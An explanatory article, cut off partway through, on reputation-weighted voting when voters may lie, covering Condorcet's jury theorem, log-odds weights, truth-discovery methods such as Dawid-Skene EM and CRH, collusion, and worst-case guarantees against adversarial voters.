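# Reputation-weighted voting when voters may lie: what truth discovery and peer prediction can guarantee

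## How reputation-weighted voting works and how a vote can be false

Reputation-weighted voting settles questions of fact by vote. An organiser asks a crowd a question, keeps a running score of how well each voter has done in the past, and gives more weight to the votes of high scorers. The method is used where many people have opinions but few facts have been checked, for example to combine image labels from paid strangers, pick the best reply on a question-and-answer site, or decide which notes to show under a disputed post.

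A voter's reliability is the probability that their vote matches the ground truth, which is the correct answer to the question, whether or not anyone ever checks it. Their reputation is the score the organiser keeps for them. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, calling the voter's actual reliability "trustworthiness" and the organiser's estimate of it "trust". Most of the trouble with lying voters comes from the difference between their reliability and their reputation.

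The organiser posts a question with two or more possible answers, and voters submit their ballots. For each answer, the organiser adds up the weights of the voters who chose it, then declares the answer with the largest total the winner. The organiser then compares each ballot with some standard and raises or lowers that voter's reputation. The new reputations set the weights for the next question.

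### The best weights when reliabilities are known

The case for counting votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem applies to a simple majority vote between two answers, and it makes two assumptions. The first is that voters are independent, so learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about whether another is. The second is that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right grows with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of the same coin, biased towards the truth, whose bias shows after enough tosses.

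Convergence is fast. Thirteen voters with reliability 0.8 already produce a correct majority more than 99% of the time, as Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, point out. The theorem also runs in reverse: if reliability is below one half, a bigger crowd is more surely wrong. Lying voters threaten both assumptions, since a liar can push reliability below one half and a group of liars can destroy independence. (Honest voters lose independence too when they all lean on the same evidence.)

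Real voters are not equally good, and then the simple majority wastes information. Take three independent voters: Ann, with reliability 0.9, and Ben and Cal, with 0.6 each. The majority is right in four cases:

- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- Ann and Ben are right, Cal is wrong: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216
- Ann and Cal are right, Ben is wrong: 0.216 again
- Ben and Cal are right, Ann is wrong: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

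That adds up to 79.2%. Ann alone would have been right 90% of the time, so giving everyone an equal vote made the group less accurate than its best member.

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same theorem, with a proof that Shapley had written in 1979. If votes are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, a voter with reliability p should get the weight

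log(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that this voter is right. The formula is still in service: *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) restates it with a proof of its own.

A split vote shows why the weights use logarithms. Suppose Ann votes yes while Ben and Cal vote no. If yes is the truth, this pattern has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If no is the truth, it has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Yes is four times as likely, so the organiser should side with Ann against the majority. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of weights. With natural logarithms, Ann's weight is 2.20, and Ben and Cal have 0.41 each. Ben and Cal can never outvote Ann, so the weighted vote always matches hers and is right 90% of the time.

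Weaker voters can still improve a weighted vote. Shapley and Grofman give the example of five voters with reliabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time and either of the best two alone 90%, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The two strong voters decide the result when they agree. If they split, the other three break the tie by majority, which is more accurate than tossing a coin.

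A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own reliability, so the organiser of a running scheme can compute it once and use it in any group. The weight's effect on the result also depends on the other voters, and sometimes changes abruptly. In a group of three with reliabilities 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule is to follow the third voter. If the first voter's reliability rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority, so a modest error in one reputation can change who decides.

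### Two ways to update a reputation

All of this assumes that the organiser knows how reliable each voter is. In practice, the organiser has a record of past ballots and must choose something to compare them with.

The better standard is a verified answer, which the organiser learns from a trusted source. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) estimates a voter's reliability as k/m, where m is the number of checked questions the voter has answered and k is the number they got right. Short records need care, because the log-odds formula would give infinite weight to a voter with three right answers out of three. But with enough checked questions, k/m approaches the voter's true reliability, provided that reliability stays constant.

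Weather forecasts and stock tips can eventually be checked against verified answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) lists reasons why this may not work for other questions. There may be no objective outcome, as with the "quality" of a product. The facts may be known only to people who do not publish them. The outcome may arrive too late to motivate anyone. It may also depend on the votes themselves. For example, an admissions committee member with an effective veto can always make the outcome match her negative rating, because that rating causes the rejection.

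Many schemes therefore use the other standard, their own declared result. The question-and-answer site MSN QnA gave voters 1 point for casting a vote and 4 points for voting for the winning reply, according to Lee, Mendes Rodrigues and colleagues in *Model for Voter Scoring and Best Answer Selection in Community Q&A Services*. Community Notes, where users of the social network X write and rate corrections to posts, has a "Rater Helpfulness Score". Its documentation page *contributor scores* says this score counts how many of a contributor's valid ratings matched the note's final status, then subtracts penalties. Ratings made after the status is clear earn nothing, because otherwise anyone could build a score by rating old notes to match their known status.

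A scheme of this type rewards agreement with the weighted majority. That was arguably fine on MSN QnA, where Lee and colleagues assume that no judgment of quality exists outside the community, so only agreement can be measured. That assumption is false for a question of fact, where the weighted majority can agree on a wrong answer and the scheme will reward voters for giving it.

Suppose, for example, the organiser knows nothing about Ann, Ben and Cal, gives them some initial weights, and records how often each agrees with the declared result. After many questions, the organiser puts these agreement rates into the log-odds formula as if they were reliabilities.

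| Starting weights | Agreement with the declared result (Ann, Ben, Cal) | Result is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82%, 76%, 76% | 79.2% |
| Ann decides alone | 100%, 58%, 58% | 90% |
| Ben decides alone | 58%, 100%, 52% | 60% |

In every row, the new weights lead to the same decisions as the old ones. From an equal start, Ann earns the highest score, but Ben and Cal together still outweigh her (2.31 against 1.52), and the group stays at 79.2% permanently. If the organiser starts by trusting Ben, his record is perfect because the scheme compares him with himself. Nobody lies in this example. If votes were scored against verified answers instead, all three starting points would lead to the 90% rule. Better methods can extract more from the same ballots than counting how often each voter agrees with the winner, and the first of the four views below is largely about how they do this.

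Rewarding agreement also changes what people report. Miller and colleagues imagine a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a pleasant experience 85% of the time if it is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A buyer who has an unpleasant experience can calculate that the next buyer still has about a 54% chance of a pleasant one. If she earns points for matching the next report, her best move is to report a pleasant experience. This improves her reputation but hides the information the organiser most needs.

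### Four sources of false votes

A vote can be false for quite different reasons, and the weights above cope with some of them much better than with others.

The mathematics was built for honest error, in which a voter reports what they believe and is sometimes wrong. A fixed reliability describes this voter well if their chance of error is the same for every question and their errors are independent of other voters' errors. Crowdsourcing researchers call this the "one-coin model". It is a tolerable simplification for honest people, even though they find some questions harder than others.

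A vote can also be false because the voter made little effort. Forming an opinion takes time, and Miller and colleagues treat getting people to make the effort as a separate problem from getting them to be honest. A voter who flips a coin between two answers has reliability one half and a log-odds weight of zero, so a scheme that has the voter's reliability can discard the vote without losing information. Lee and colleagues simulated random voters on their question-and-answer data and found that a score based on agreement also gave them lower scores, because random votes do not consistently agree with anything. But a voter who guesses what most others will say, without considering the question, earns a good score for agreement and adds no information.

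A fixed reliability number can fail when even one voter lies. The formula can handle someone who lies at a constant rate: a voter who is right only 20% of the time gets a negative weight, so the organiser counts each of their votes for the opposite answer. But a liar who knows the formula can exploit this. Bai and colleagues warn that a malicious voter with a bad reputation could start to vote correctly on purpose, so that the reversal pushes the result towards the wrong answer. They advise the organiser to ignore voters whose reliability is below one half and never to reverse their votes. It is more worrying when a liar builds a good reputation first. Someone who votes correctly on forty-nine unimportant questions and lies on the fiftieth, where money is at stake, has a record of 98% even though their reliability on that last question was zero.

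*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) divides crowd workers into honest ones, who follow a probability model whether they are accurate or not, and adversarial ones, who need not follow any.

A coalition is a group of voters who coordinate their ballots. Even accurate individual reliabilities are not enough to weight their votes correctly. Suppose five voters each have a true reliability of 0.8. Their combined log-odds weight is 6.93, enough to outvote seventeen honest voters with reliability 0.6. If the five secretly copy one member's ballot, each is still right 80% of the time, so their individual reliabilities remain correct. But their five ballots now provide only as much information as one, which four of those honest voters should be able to outvote. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* addresses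 this setting by dropping the one-coin model for almost half of the workers, whose errors may depend on the task and who may collude perfectly.

Voters do form coalitions. Lee and colleagues quote an MSN QnA user who openly promised friends' votes to whoever gave the best argument. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a particular note "not helpful". The note had earned "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed, and it lost that status about a day after the appeal. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found at least twenty other such appeals on that channel and a second one. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the appeals were almost certainly meant to influence the ratings.

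An agreement score is poorly suited to detecting collusion. Lee and colleagues concede that their method treats colluding voters the same way it treats genuine consensus. In their simulations, colluders did stand out when they worked together on many questions, because real people rarely agree that closely.

### What a guarantee can promise

Papers on these schemes often state that a method is "robust" or "reliable", and the words cover three kinds of promise.

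Probable correctness means that, given certain assumptions about the voters, the declared answer is right with at least some stated probability. Berend and Kontorovich prove such a guarantee for log-odds weights when the voters' reliabilities are known. Their bound uses Φ, the sum over all voters of (p − ½) · ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is a voter's reliability. The chance of a wrong result is at most exp(−Φ/2). For Ann, Ben and Cal, this bound is 62%, which is too loose to be useful because the true chance is 10%. For 500 independent voters with reliability 0.6, it is about 1 in 25,000. The bound assumes that voters err independently, so it is no longer guaranteed if some of them collude.

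A bounded-harm guarantee limits the damage an attacker can do. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities can do no more than c of damage, measured as added prediction error summed over all items. They need no assumption about how many of the other raters are honest. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a similar guarantee for people deciding whom to deal with: the worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the number of dealings and does not depend on the number of users. A system can meet such a guarantee and still be useless, since, as Resnick and Sami note, a recommender that threw away every rating would be perfectly secure.

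Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium when no voter can gain by being the only one to lie. Miller and colleagues design payments under which a voter who expects the others to report honestly does strictly better by reporting honestly too. The payments don't guarantee this for a voter who expects the others to lie. Even if every voter is honest, the crowd may still get the answer wrong, because honest voters can be mistaken.

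There are four main approaches to the problem, each offering a different mix of these guarantees. Truth discovery uses the votes alone to estimate both the correct answers and the voters' reliability, assuming that reliable voters tend to agree with one another. A second approach assumes that some share of the voters may do anything, including conspire, and looks for methods that still recover the truth. Influence limits cap how far any one voter can move the result, and raise the cap only as that voter proves useful. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues began, scores each report against other voters' reports so that voters do best by reporting honestly when others do.

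## First view: agreement among voters reveals who is reliable

Truth discovery relies on voters making mistakes independently. If they do, two careful voters will often agree because both are usually right, while a careless voter will agree with any other voter about as often as by chance.

Suppose 101 people answer the same long list of yes/no questions. Three are experts who are right 90% of the time, and the other 98 flip coins. A simple majority vote is right only about 60% of the time, because the coin flips usually outweigh the experts' votes. But two experts give the same answer to 82% of the questions (both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%), while any pair that includes a coin flipper agrees on 50%. An organiser who compares pairs can pick out the three experts without checking whether any answer is correct, and a majority vote among those three is right 97% of the time.

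The list of questions has to be long. With twenty questions, six or seven of the pairs that include a coin flipper will agree at least 17 times by luck, and there are only three pairs of experts. With a thousand questions, no pair that includes a coin flipper will agree close to 82% of the time.

Pairwise agreement can even give exact reliabilities. Take Ann, Ben and Cal again, with reliabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Scoring them against the declared result, from an equal start, left the group at 79.2% accuracy permanently. Two voters with reliabilities p and r who err independently give the same answer with probability

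½ + 2(p − ½)(r − ½).

So Ann agrees with each of Ben and Cal 58% of the time, while Ben and Cal agree with each other 52% of the time. The excesses over one half are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02. Multiplying Ann's two excesses and dividing by the third gives 0.32. By the formula, this equals 2(p − ½)², so Ann's p is 0.9. The same steps give 0.6 for Ben and for Cal. The organiser can now use the correct log-odds weights, and accuracy rises to 90%.

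The equations have a second solution because a square root can be negative. If Ann were right 10% of the time, Ben and Cal each 40%, and the correct answer to every question were reversed, the ballots would look the same. Truth discovery needs an assumption to rule this out, usually that voters are right more than half the time on average.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to estimate clinicians' error rates when nobody knew the patient's true condition. Their model gives each voter a confusion matrix, a table of how often the voter gives each answer when each possible answer is true.

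The matrix is more flexible than a single reliability number. A nervous doctor might flag 95% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, and the matrix records both rates. A voter who always says "yes" looks reliable if most correct answers are "yes", but the matrix shows that the voter behaves the same way whichever answer is true, so the vote carries no information.

The difficulty is circular: the organiser needs the answers to work out the matrices, and the matrices to work out the answers. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a rough guess at the answers and alternates between two steps:

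1. In the M-step, treat the current probabilities of the answers as correct and estimate each voter's error rates from them.
2. In the E-step, treat those error rates as correct and recompute the probability of each answer.

When each voter has a single reliability number p, the M-step sets it to the average probability, under the current guess, of the answers that voter gave. In the E-step, each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p), as in the log-odds rule.

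Here are five voters, A to E, and five questions. The starting guess is the share of voters who said "yes".

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Probability of "yes" at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | yes | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 60% | 81% |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | no | 20% | 13% |
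| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | no | 40% | 65% |

The M-step comes first. Voter A's five answers have starting probabilities of 80%, 80%, 60%, 80% and 40%, so A's estimated reliability is their average, 0.68. B voted the same way and also gets 0.68. D gets 0.60, and C and E get 0.56 each.

The E-step on question 5 starts from even odds. A and B each multiply the odds of "yes" by 0.68/0.32, or about 2.13. D divides them by 1.5, and C and E each divide them by about 1.27. After this one round, the odds are 1.86 to 1, a 65% chance of "yes", even though three of the five voters said "no".

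Further rounds push the estimates for A and B towards 1, with D at 0.6 and C and E at 0.4. Five questions are little evidence for estimates so close to 1. A and B received them because they never disagreed with each other, and two accounts run by the same person would have received them for the same reason.

EM can miss the estimates that make the observed votes most probable, although Dawid and Skene, in their abstract, call it a "slow but sure" way to find them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that each round improves the fit, but the process can stop at a solution that is best only among those nearby. For example, if EM starts from complete trust in Ben, it stays there, just as scoring by agreement did.

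### TruthFinder, CRH and a score for question-and-answer sites

Researchers who study conflicting websites use the same loop with other formulas. Pasternack and Roth (2013), in *Latent Credibility Analysis*, describe the update rule of TruthFinder, an early algorithm of this kind. It gives each source s a trust score T(s). The belief in a claim is

1 − (the product of 1 − T(s) over all sources s that make the claim),

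and a source's new trust score is the average belief in its claims. The idea is that a claim is false only if every source behind it is wrong.

Pasternack and Roth object that the resulting numbers are not proper probabilities. If two sources with trust 0.9 give one birth year for a politician and two with trust 0.8 give another, TruthFinder assigns the two years beliefs of 0.99 and 0.96, although at most one can be right. The rule also never lowers the belief in a claim when a bad source supports it, so ten sources with trust 0.3 produce a belief of 0.97, higher than the 0.9 produced by one source with trust 0.9.

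Their own models use explicit probabilities again, and one of them, GuessLCA, accounts for voters who follow the crowd. A source either knows the truth, with probability H, or guesses. One option is to assume that guesses follow each claim's popularity. If 90% of sources already give the right answer, a pure guesser gives it 90% of the time and a source with H = 0.8 gives it 98% of the time, so a right answer is very weak evidence of knowledge. If only 10% give the right answer, the guesser gives it 10% of the time and the other source 82%, so a right answer is strong evidence of knowledge.

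CRH, short for "conflict resolution on heterogeneous data", comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*. It replaces probabilities with a loss, which measures how far a source's claims are from the current estimate of the truth. Given the weights, CRH picks the answers with the smallest total weighted loss. For categories this is a weighted vote, and for numbers with squared loss it is a weighted average. Given the answers, each source's new weight is

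−log(the source's loss / the total loss of all sources).

A source responsible for 5% of the total loss gets a weight of 3.0, and one responsible for 80% gets 0.2. A follow-up, *Conflicts to Harmony* (2016), applies the framework to weather, stock and flight data, where sources report several types of value at once.

CRH weights differ from log-odds weights, and the difference matters when many voters are guessing. Even if the losses of the 101 voters above were measured against the truth, an expert would get a weight of 6.2 and a coin flipper 4.6, so the 98 coin flippers would still swamp the three experts. Dividing each loss by the largest loss instead of the total solves this particular problem, because the worst voters then get a weight of zero.

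Lee and colleagues proposed a voter score for MSN QnA that is based on agreement among voters and doesn't estimate true answers. For each question, the site adds up the scores of everyone who chose the same answer as the voter, divides by the total score of all voters, and takes the square root. The voter's score is the average of these numbers over all questions, counting skipped questions as zero. Because scores depend on other scores, the site starts everyone at 1 and recalculates until the scores settle.

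With one question and a three-to-two split, the majority voters get 0.83 each and the minority voters get 0.55 each, which is the three-to-two ratio the designers wanted. Without the square root, every recalculation would multiply the ratio by 1.5 again, and the minority would end up with nothing.

Lee and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent set of scores exists. The theorem doesn't show that there is only one such set, or that high scorers are right. On real MSN QnA data, the method changed the winning reply for 33% of the sampled answers tagged "Fun", 30% tagged "Technology" and 38% tagged "Philosophy". There were no verified answers to show whether these changes were improvements. Because skipped questions count as zero, the score measures how active voters are as well as how much they agree with others.

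### Guarantees on the error rate

For decades the case for EM was that it worked in practice. Since about 2011, researchers have proved how many voters and questions certain truth discovery methods need.

In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) study workers who each answer one batch of yes/no questions and may never return. The organiser assigns questions to batches at random. The algorithm then passes estimates back and forth between questions and workers. To judge a worker, it compares their answers with the other workers' answers, weighted by how trustworthy those workers seem. It leaves out the worker's own answers, so nobody can look reliable, as Ben did, by agreeing with themselves.

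Their bound depends on the crowd's quality, q, the average of (2p − 1)² over all workers. A coin flipper contributes 0 and a perfect worker contributes 1. To bring the error rate below ε, the organiser needs a number of votes per question proportional to (1/q) · log(1/ε). No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even one that chooses each new assignment after seeing the earlier answers.

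The guarantee describes how error falls more accurately than how large it is. If 30% of workers are always right and the rest answer by coin flip, the main term of the bound is still 24% with thirty votes per question and thirty questions per worker. The proof also requires a huge number of questions, although simulations with 1,000 questions showed the same exponential fall in errors.

The method stops working below a certain amount of data. If each question goes to ℓ workers, each worker answers r questions, and (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² is less than 1, further rounds make the results worse, and the organiser can do no better than a simple majority. Karger and colleagues saw the same threshold with EM. If a tenth of the crowd is perfect and the rest flip coins, twelve workers per question and twelve questions per worker are enough to pass the threshold, but ten of each are not.

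Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for EM by choosing its starting point with a spectral method, which estimates reliabilities from the pattern of agreement in the whole crowd. When each voter has one reliability number, the method uses the calculation that recovered Ann's 0.9, comparing each voter with the most informative pair of other voters. For full confusion matrices, it splits the voters into three groups and uses the answers of pairs and triples of groups. If there are enough voters and questions, one round of EM from this starting point labels every question correctly with high probability.

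The number of voters needed depends on how much their behaviour changes with the truth. On yes/no questions, a voter with reliability p contributes (2p − 1) · ln(p/(1 − p)) to the total. An expert at 0.9 contributes 1.76, a voter at 0.6 contributes 0.08 and a coin flipper contributes nothing, so one expert is worth about 22 of the 0.6 voters. A few experts can therefore make up for a mostly unreliable crowd. Gao and Zhou (2013) prove in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that the error of a Dawid-Skene estimator falls exponentially. Zhang and colleagues cite their result that a simple majority, by contrast, is almost a random guess when there are many spammers and few experts.

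The number of questions is the more demanding requirement. In the single-number version, the bound contains the sixth power of the distance between one half and the reliability of the third most informative voter. If that voter's reliability is 0.6 instead of 0.9, this factor alone multiplies the required number of questions by 4,096. The bound for full confusion matrices is even more demanding. However, the proof allows some voters to be no better than chance. In the version with full matrices, each of the three groups only has to give the correct answer more often, on average, than any particular wrong one.

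Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), in *Who moderates the moderators?*, replace the assumption about the average with one trusted person. They consider a website that uses readers' ratings to find abusive posts. With no knowledge about the raters, they note, nobody can beat a random guess. But if the site knows a single rater who is right more than half the time, that rater settles which of the two mirror-image solutions is correct, and their algorithm's error falls to zero as ratings accumulate. However, according to Zhang and colleagues, guaranteeing an error rate of δ this way requires the numbers of voters and questions to grow with 1/δ², while their own method requires them to grow only with log(1/δ).

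### How the methods perform on real labels

Zhang and colleagues compared these algorithms on five sets of crowd labels with known answers. The table gives the percentage of questions each method got wrong.

| Task | Simple majority | EM, majority start | EM, spectral start | Karger and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 27.8 |
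| Whether one sentence implies another | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 39.8 | 49.1 |
| Document quality | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 52.0 | 43.0 |
| Dog breeds | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 31.7 | – |
| Relevance of search results | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 42.9 | – |

EM beat simple majority voting on every task and cut errors by more than half on the bird labels. This is good evidence that ordinary crowd votes contain usable information about who is reliable. Starting EM with the spectral method, which the proof depends on, gave almost the same results as starting from vote shares.

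The other two methods also come with theorems, but they mostly did worse than counting votes, so a proof is a poor guide to which method will work best on real people. Ghosh and colleagues' method got 49% wrong on the sentence task, about as bad as flipping a coin. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these algorithms rely on idealised assumptions that the real data did not meet.

### Using the average distance from other voters

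A simpler method may be enough. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2023) bases each voter's weight on a single quantity, the average distance between that voter's answers and everyone else's. This works because good voters tend to give similar answers, while bad voters differ from one another as well as from the good ones. The paper calls this the "Anna Karenina principle", after Tolstoy's line about happy families.

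For squared distances, their theorem states that a voter's expected average distance from the others equals

f + μ − 2⟨b, B⟩.

Here f is the voter's expected distance from the truth, μ is the average of f across the population, b is the voter's systematic bias, B is the population's average bias, and the brackets measure how far the two biases point the same way. If B is zero, the last term vanishes and, given enough data, ranking voters by their distance from each other gives the same order as ranking them by their distance from the truth.

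A shared bias makes the result much weaker. Suppose the true answer is 0 and nearly everyone says 1. One voter says −1 and another says 3. Both are 2 away from the crowd, so they look equally good, although the second voter's squared error is nine times as large. Without assumptions about bias, Meir and colleagues can guarantee only that their method separates voters whose expected squared error is more than nine times the average from voters who are better than average. They show that nine is the best possible factor.

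Averaging also discards information. In the crowd of three experts and 98 coin flippers, two experts agree 82% of the time, but an expert's average agreement with everyone else is only 50.6%, compared with 50% for a coin flipper. The organiser has to detect a gap of 0.6 percentage points, whereas a method that looked at pairs could use a gap of 32 points. An earlier version of the work, *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2019), proves that the measured distance gets close to its expected value with enough voters and questions. In its bound, halving the tolerated error takes four times as many voters and four times as many questions.

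In the 2023 experiments, Meir and colleagues repeatedly drew ten voters and fifteen questions from existing datasets. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means the same error as equal weights and −30% means 46% less error. An iterative version, which recalculates each voter's distance using the latest weights, improved on equal weights in all thirteen real multiple-choice datasets, with scores from −1% on some forecasting questions to −30% on identifying flags. It did not help with numerical ratings of emotion, where it scored +2%. Karger and colleagues' algorithm made results worse on all four forecasting sets, much as it had in the earlier comparison.

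Distance works even when the answers are not options on a list, which is a practical advantage over Dawid-Skene. Meir and colleagues also used it on translations and on outlines that volunteers had traced on microscope images.

Meir and colleagues admit that voters who submit similar answers, perhaps strategically, can boost their own weights. Iteration may make this worse. They think the iterative version does well on real data because it gradually relies on the largest and most consistent set of voters, and a disciplined coalition could be that set. The 2019 version notes that spectral methods can sometimes identify "cartels" of like-minded workers, which a plain average cannot do.

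### Believed accuracy and actual accuracy

Every method so far estimates voters' reliabilities, which the organiser uses to set weights and to judge how far to trust the result. Bai and colleagues separate the question of whether the weighted vote is as accurate as the organiser believes from the question of how much less accurate errors in the estimates make it.

Their answer to the first question is that believed accuracy equals actual accuracy on average if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose the organiser assigns a group of voters a reliability of 0.7, when half of them are at 0.9 and half at 0.5. The organiser overestimates some votes and underestimates others, and the errors cancel exactly. This holds however spread out the true reliabilities are, as long as voters are independent.

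The errors still reduce accuracy, because an organiser who knew the true values could choose better weights. Take four voters with estimated reliabilities of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6. The weighted vote is right 84.5% of the time. If each true reliability lies within 0.05 of its estimate, knowing the true values would add at most 5 percentage points, by Bai and colleagues' bound. Often it would add nothing, since small changes in the weights usually leave the same combinations of voters winning. In their simulations, overestimating a voter tended to do more damage than underestimating one, so they recommend erring on the low side.

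This result depends heavily on unbiasedness, and a scheme that scores voters against its own decisions is biased. An organiser who takes Ann, Ben and Cal's rates of agreement with their own majority (82%, 76% and 76%) as their reliabilities will calculate that the group is right 87.7% of the time, when the true figure is 79.2%. An organiser who starts by trusting Ben does much worse, believing that the decision is always right when it is wrong 40% of the time.

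EM reduces this problem by using the pattern of all the votes, but does not eliminate it. In the five-question example, EM eventually treated A and B as infallible. The theorem gives no assurance in that case, because an estimate of 1 is unbiased only if the voter never makes a mistake.

### The assumptions, and why labelling work may satisfy them

The guarantees hold only if voters err independently given the correct answer, the crowd leans towards the truth (or at least one known voter does), and there are enough questions with enough voters in common. The basic models also assume that a voter's error rates stay the same from one question to the next, which may not hold even if every voter is honest.

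Suppose half the questions are easy and half are misleading, and every voter is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 30% on the misleading ones. Their true average reliability is 60%. But any two of them agree on 70% of all questions on average, because the misleading ones lead them to the same mistakes. The pairwise formula then gives an estimated reliability of 82%. Adding voters and questions would make the organiser more certain of this estimate without correcting it.

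The defence is that ordinary labelling work is not much like this. A worker who sorts photographs for a few cents usually sees the object in the picture, has no interest in which label wins, and doesn't know who else is looking at it. Karger and colleagues add that the organiser can create some of the right conditions. Uploading batches in random order gives each batch a random draw from the crowd, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, stops a worker from doing the same task twice. (A worker can still open a second account, as they acknowledge.)

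They also suggest defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say, which removes the need to assume that the crowd leans towards the truth. This definition is reasonable for a question like whether a picture is suitable for children, but it doesn't help with questions of fact.

The better defence of the method is its record on real labels. All five of Zhang and colleagues' datasets surely violated the assumptions of independence and constant error rates to some degree, but EM still beat the simple majority on every one. Moderate violations by honest workers seem to reduce accuracy somewhat without ruining the method. Those workers had little reason to coordinate, though, so the results are very weak evidence of how EM performs when voters are trying to push through a particular answer.

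## Second view: plan for liars who may do anything

Truth discovery relies on each voter having steady error rates, but a deliberate liar's error rates can change. One response is to model the liars as well. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* describes "simple" adversaries, who avoid the correct answer whenever they know it, and "crafty" ones, who answer easy questions correctly and lie on harder ones. Simple adversaries can be useful, because the organiser can rule out the answers they vote for. But the experiments include only simple adversaries, and the paper notes that its statistical assumptions may not fit every crowd.

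A liar who knows the organiser's model can also choose a strategy outside it. *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information* (Wang, Muller and Sun, 2024) gives an example with three voters, of whom only the first is honest. The correct answer is A. The first voter chooses A and the second chooses B, and the organiser's rule then follows the third voter, who votes B and makes the result wrong. If the organiser expects this and does the opposite of what the third voter says, the third votes A and the result is still wrong. How often this voter lies depends on the rule, so the organiser cannot measure it first and design the rule afterwards.

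Wang and colleagues assume that attackers know the rule, because keeping it secret is poor protection. Testing a method against sample attacks isn't enough either. Muller, Wang and Sun (2020) point out in *Provably Robust Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Sources of Information* that a method can look accurate in such tests and still be open to manipulation.

The second view assumes nothing about how liars vote. They may know everyone's ballots, collude, and tell the truth when it suits them, but they usually cannot predict random choices. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (2026), for example, lets its adversary know everything about the system's past and present, but not the supervisor's future random choices. All the other assumptions are about the honest voters, chiefly how many there are and how often they are right.

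### Which honest voters are enough

Wang and colleagues call the set of honest voters in a given vote a realisation. The organiser doesn't know which realisation is true but may know the probability of each. A rule is safe under a realisation if it gives the correct answer whatever the other voters do. The rule's robustness is the total probability of the realisations under which it is safe, so the chance of a correct result is at least this high.

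Suppose Dee is honest with probability 0.95, and Eli and Fay with probability 0.6 each, independently. Independence here is only about who is honest, and those who are dishonest can still coordinate their votes. There are eight realisations, which form four pairs of opposites:

| Honest voters | Probability | Opposite case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, Eli and Fay | 34.2% | nobody | 0.8% |
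| Dee and Eli | 22.8% | Fay | 1.2% |
| Dee and Fay | 22.8% | Eli | 1.2% |
| Dee | 15.2% | Eli and Fay | 1.8% |

No rule can be safe under both realisations in a row. In the last row, for example, Dee might vote yes while Eli and Fay vote no. The correct answer is yes if Dee is the honest one, and no if Eli and Fay are. The ballots are the same in both cases, so whatever the organiser declares is wrong in one of them. The same argument works for any two realisations that have no voter in common.

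Sharing a voter is also sufficient, so a family of realisations can be safe together exactly when every two of them share a voter. Given such a family, suppose the organiser declares an answer whenever all the members of some realisation in it voted for that answer. Two realisations can never lead to different answers, because the voter they share cast only one vote. If the honest voters are one of these realisations, they all vote for the correct answer, and the organiser declares it however the others vote.

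Majority voting is safe whenever at least two of the three voters are honest. Those cases are the left-hand side of the first three rows and the right-hand side of the last, with a total probability of 81.6%. Following Dee is safe on the left-hand side of every row, with a total probability of 95%. No rule can do better, because the left-hand side is more probable in every row.

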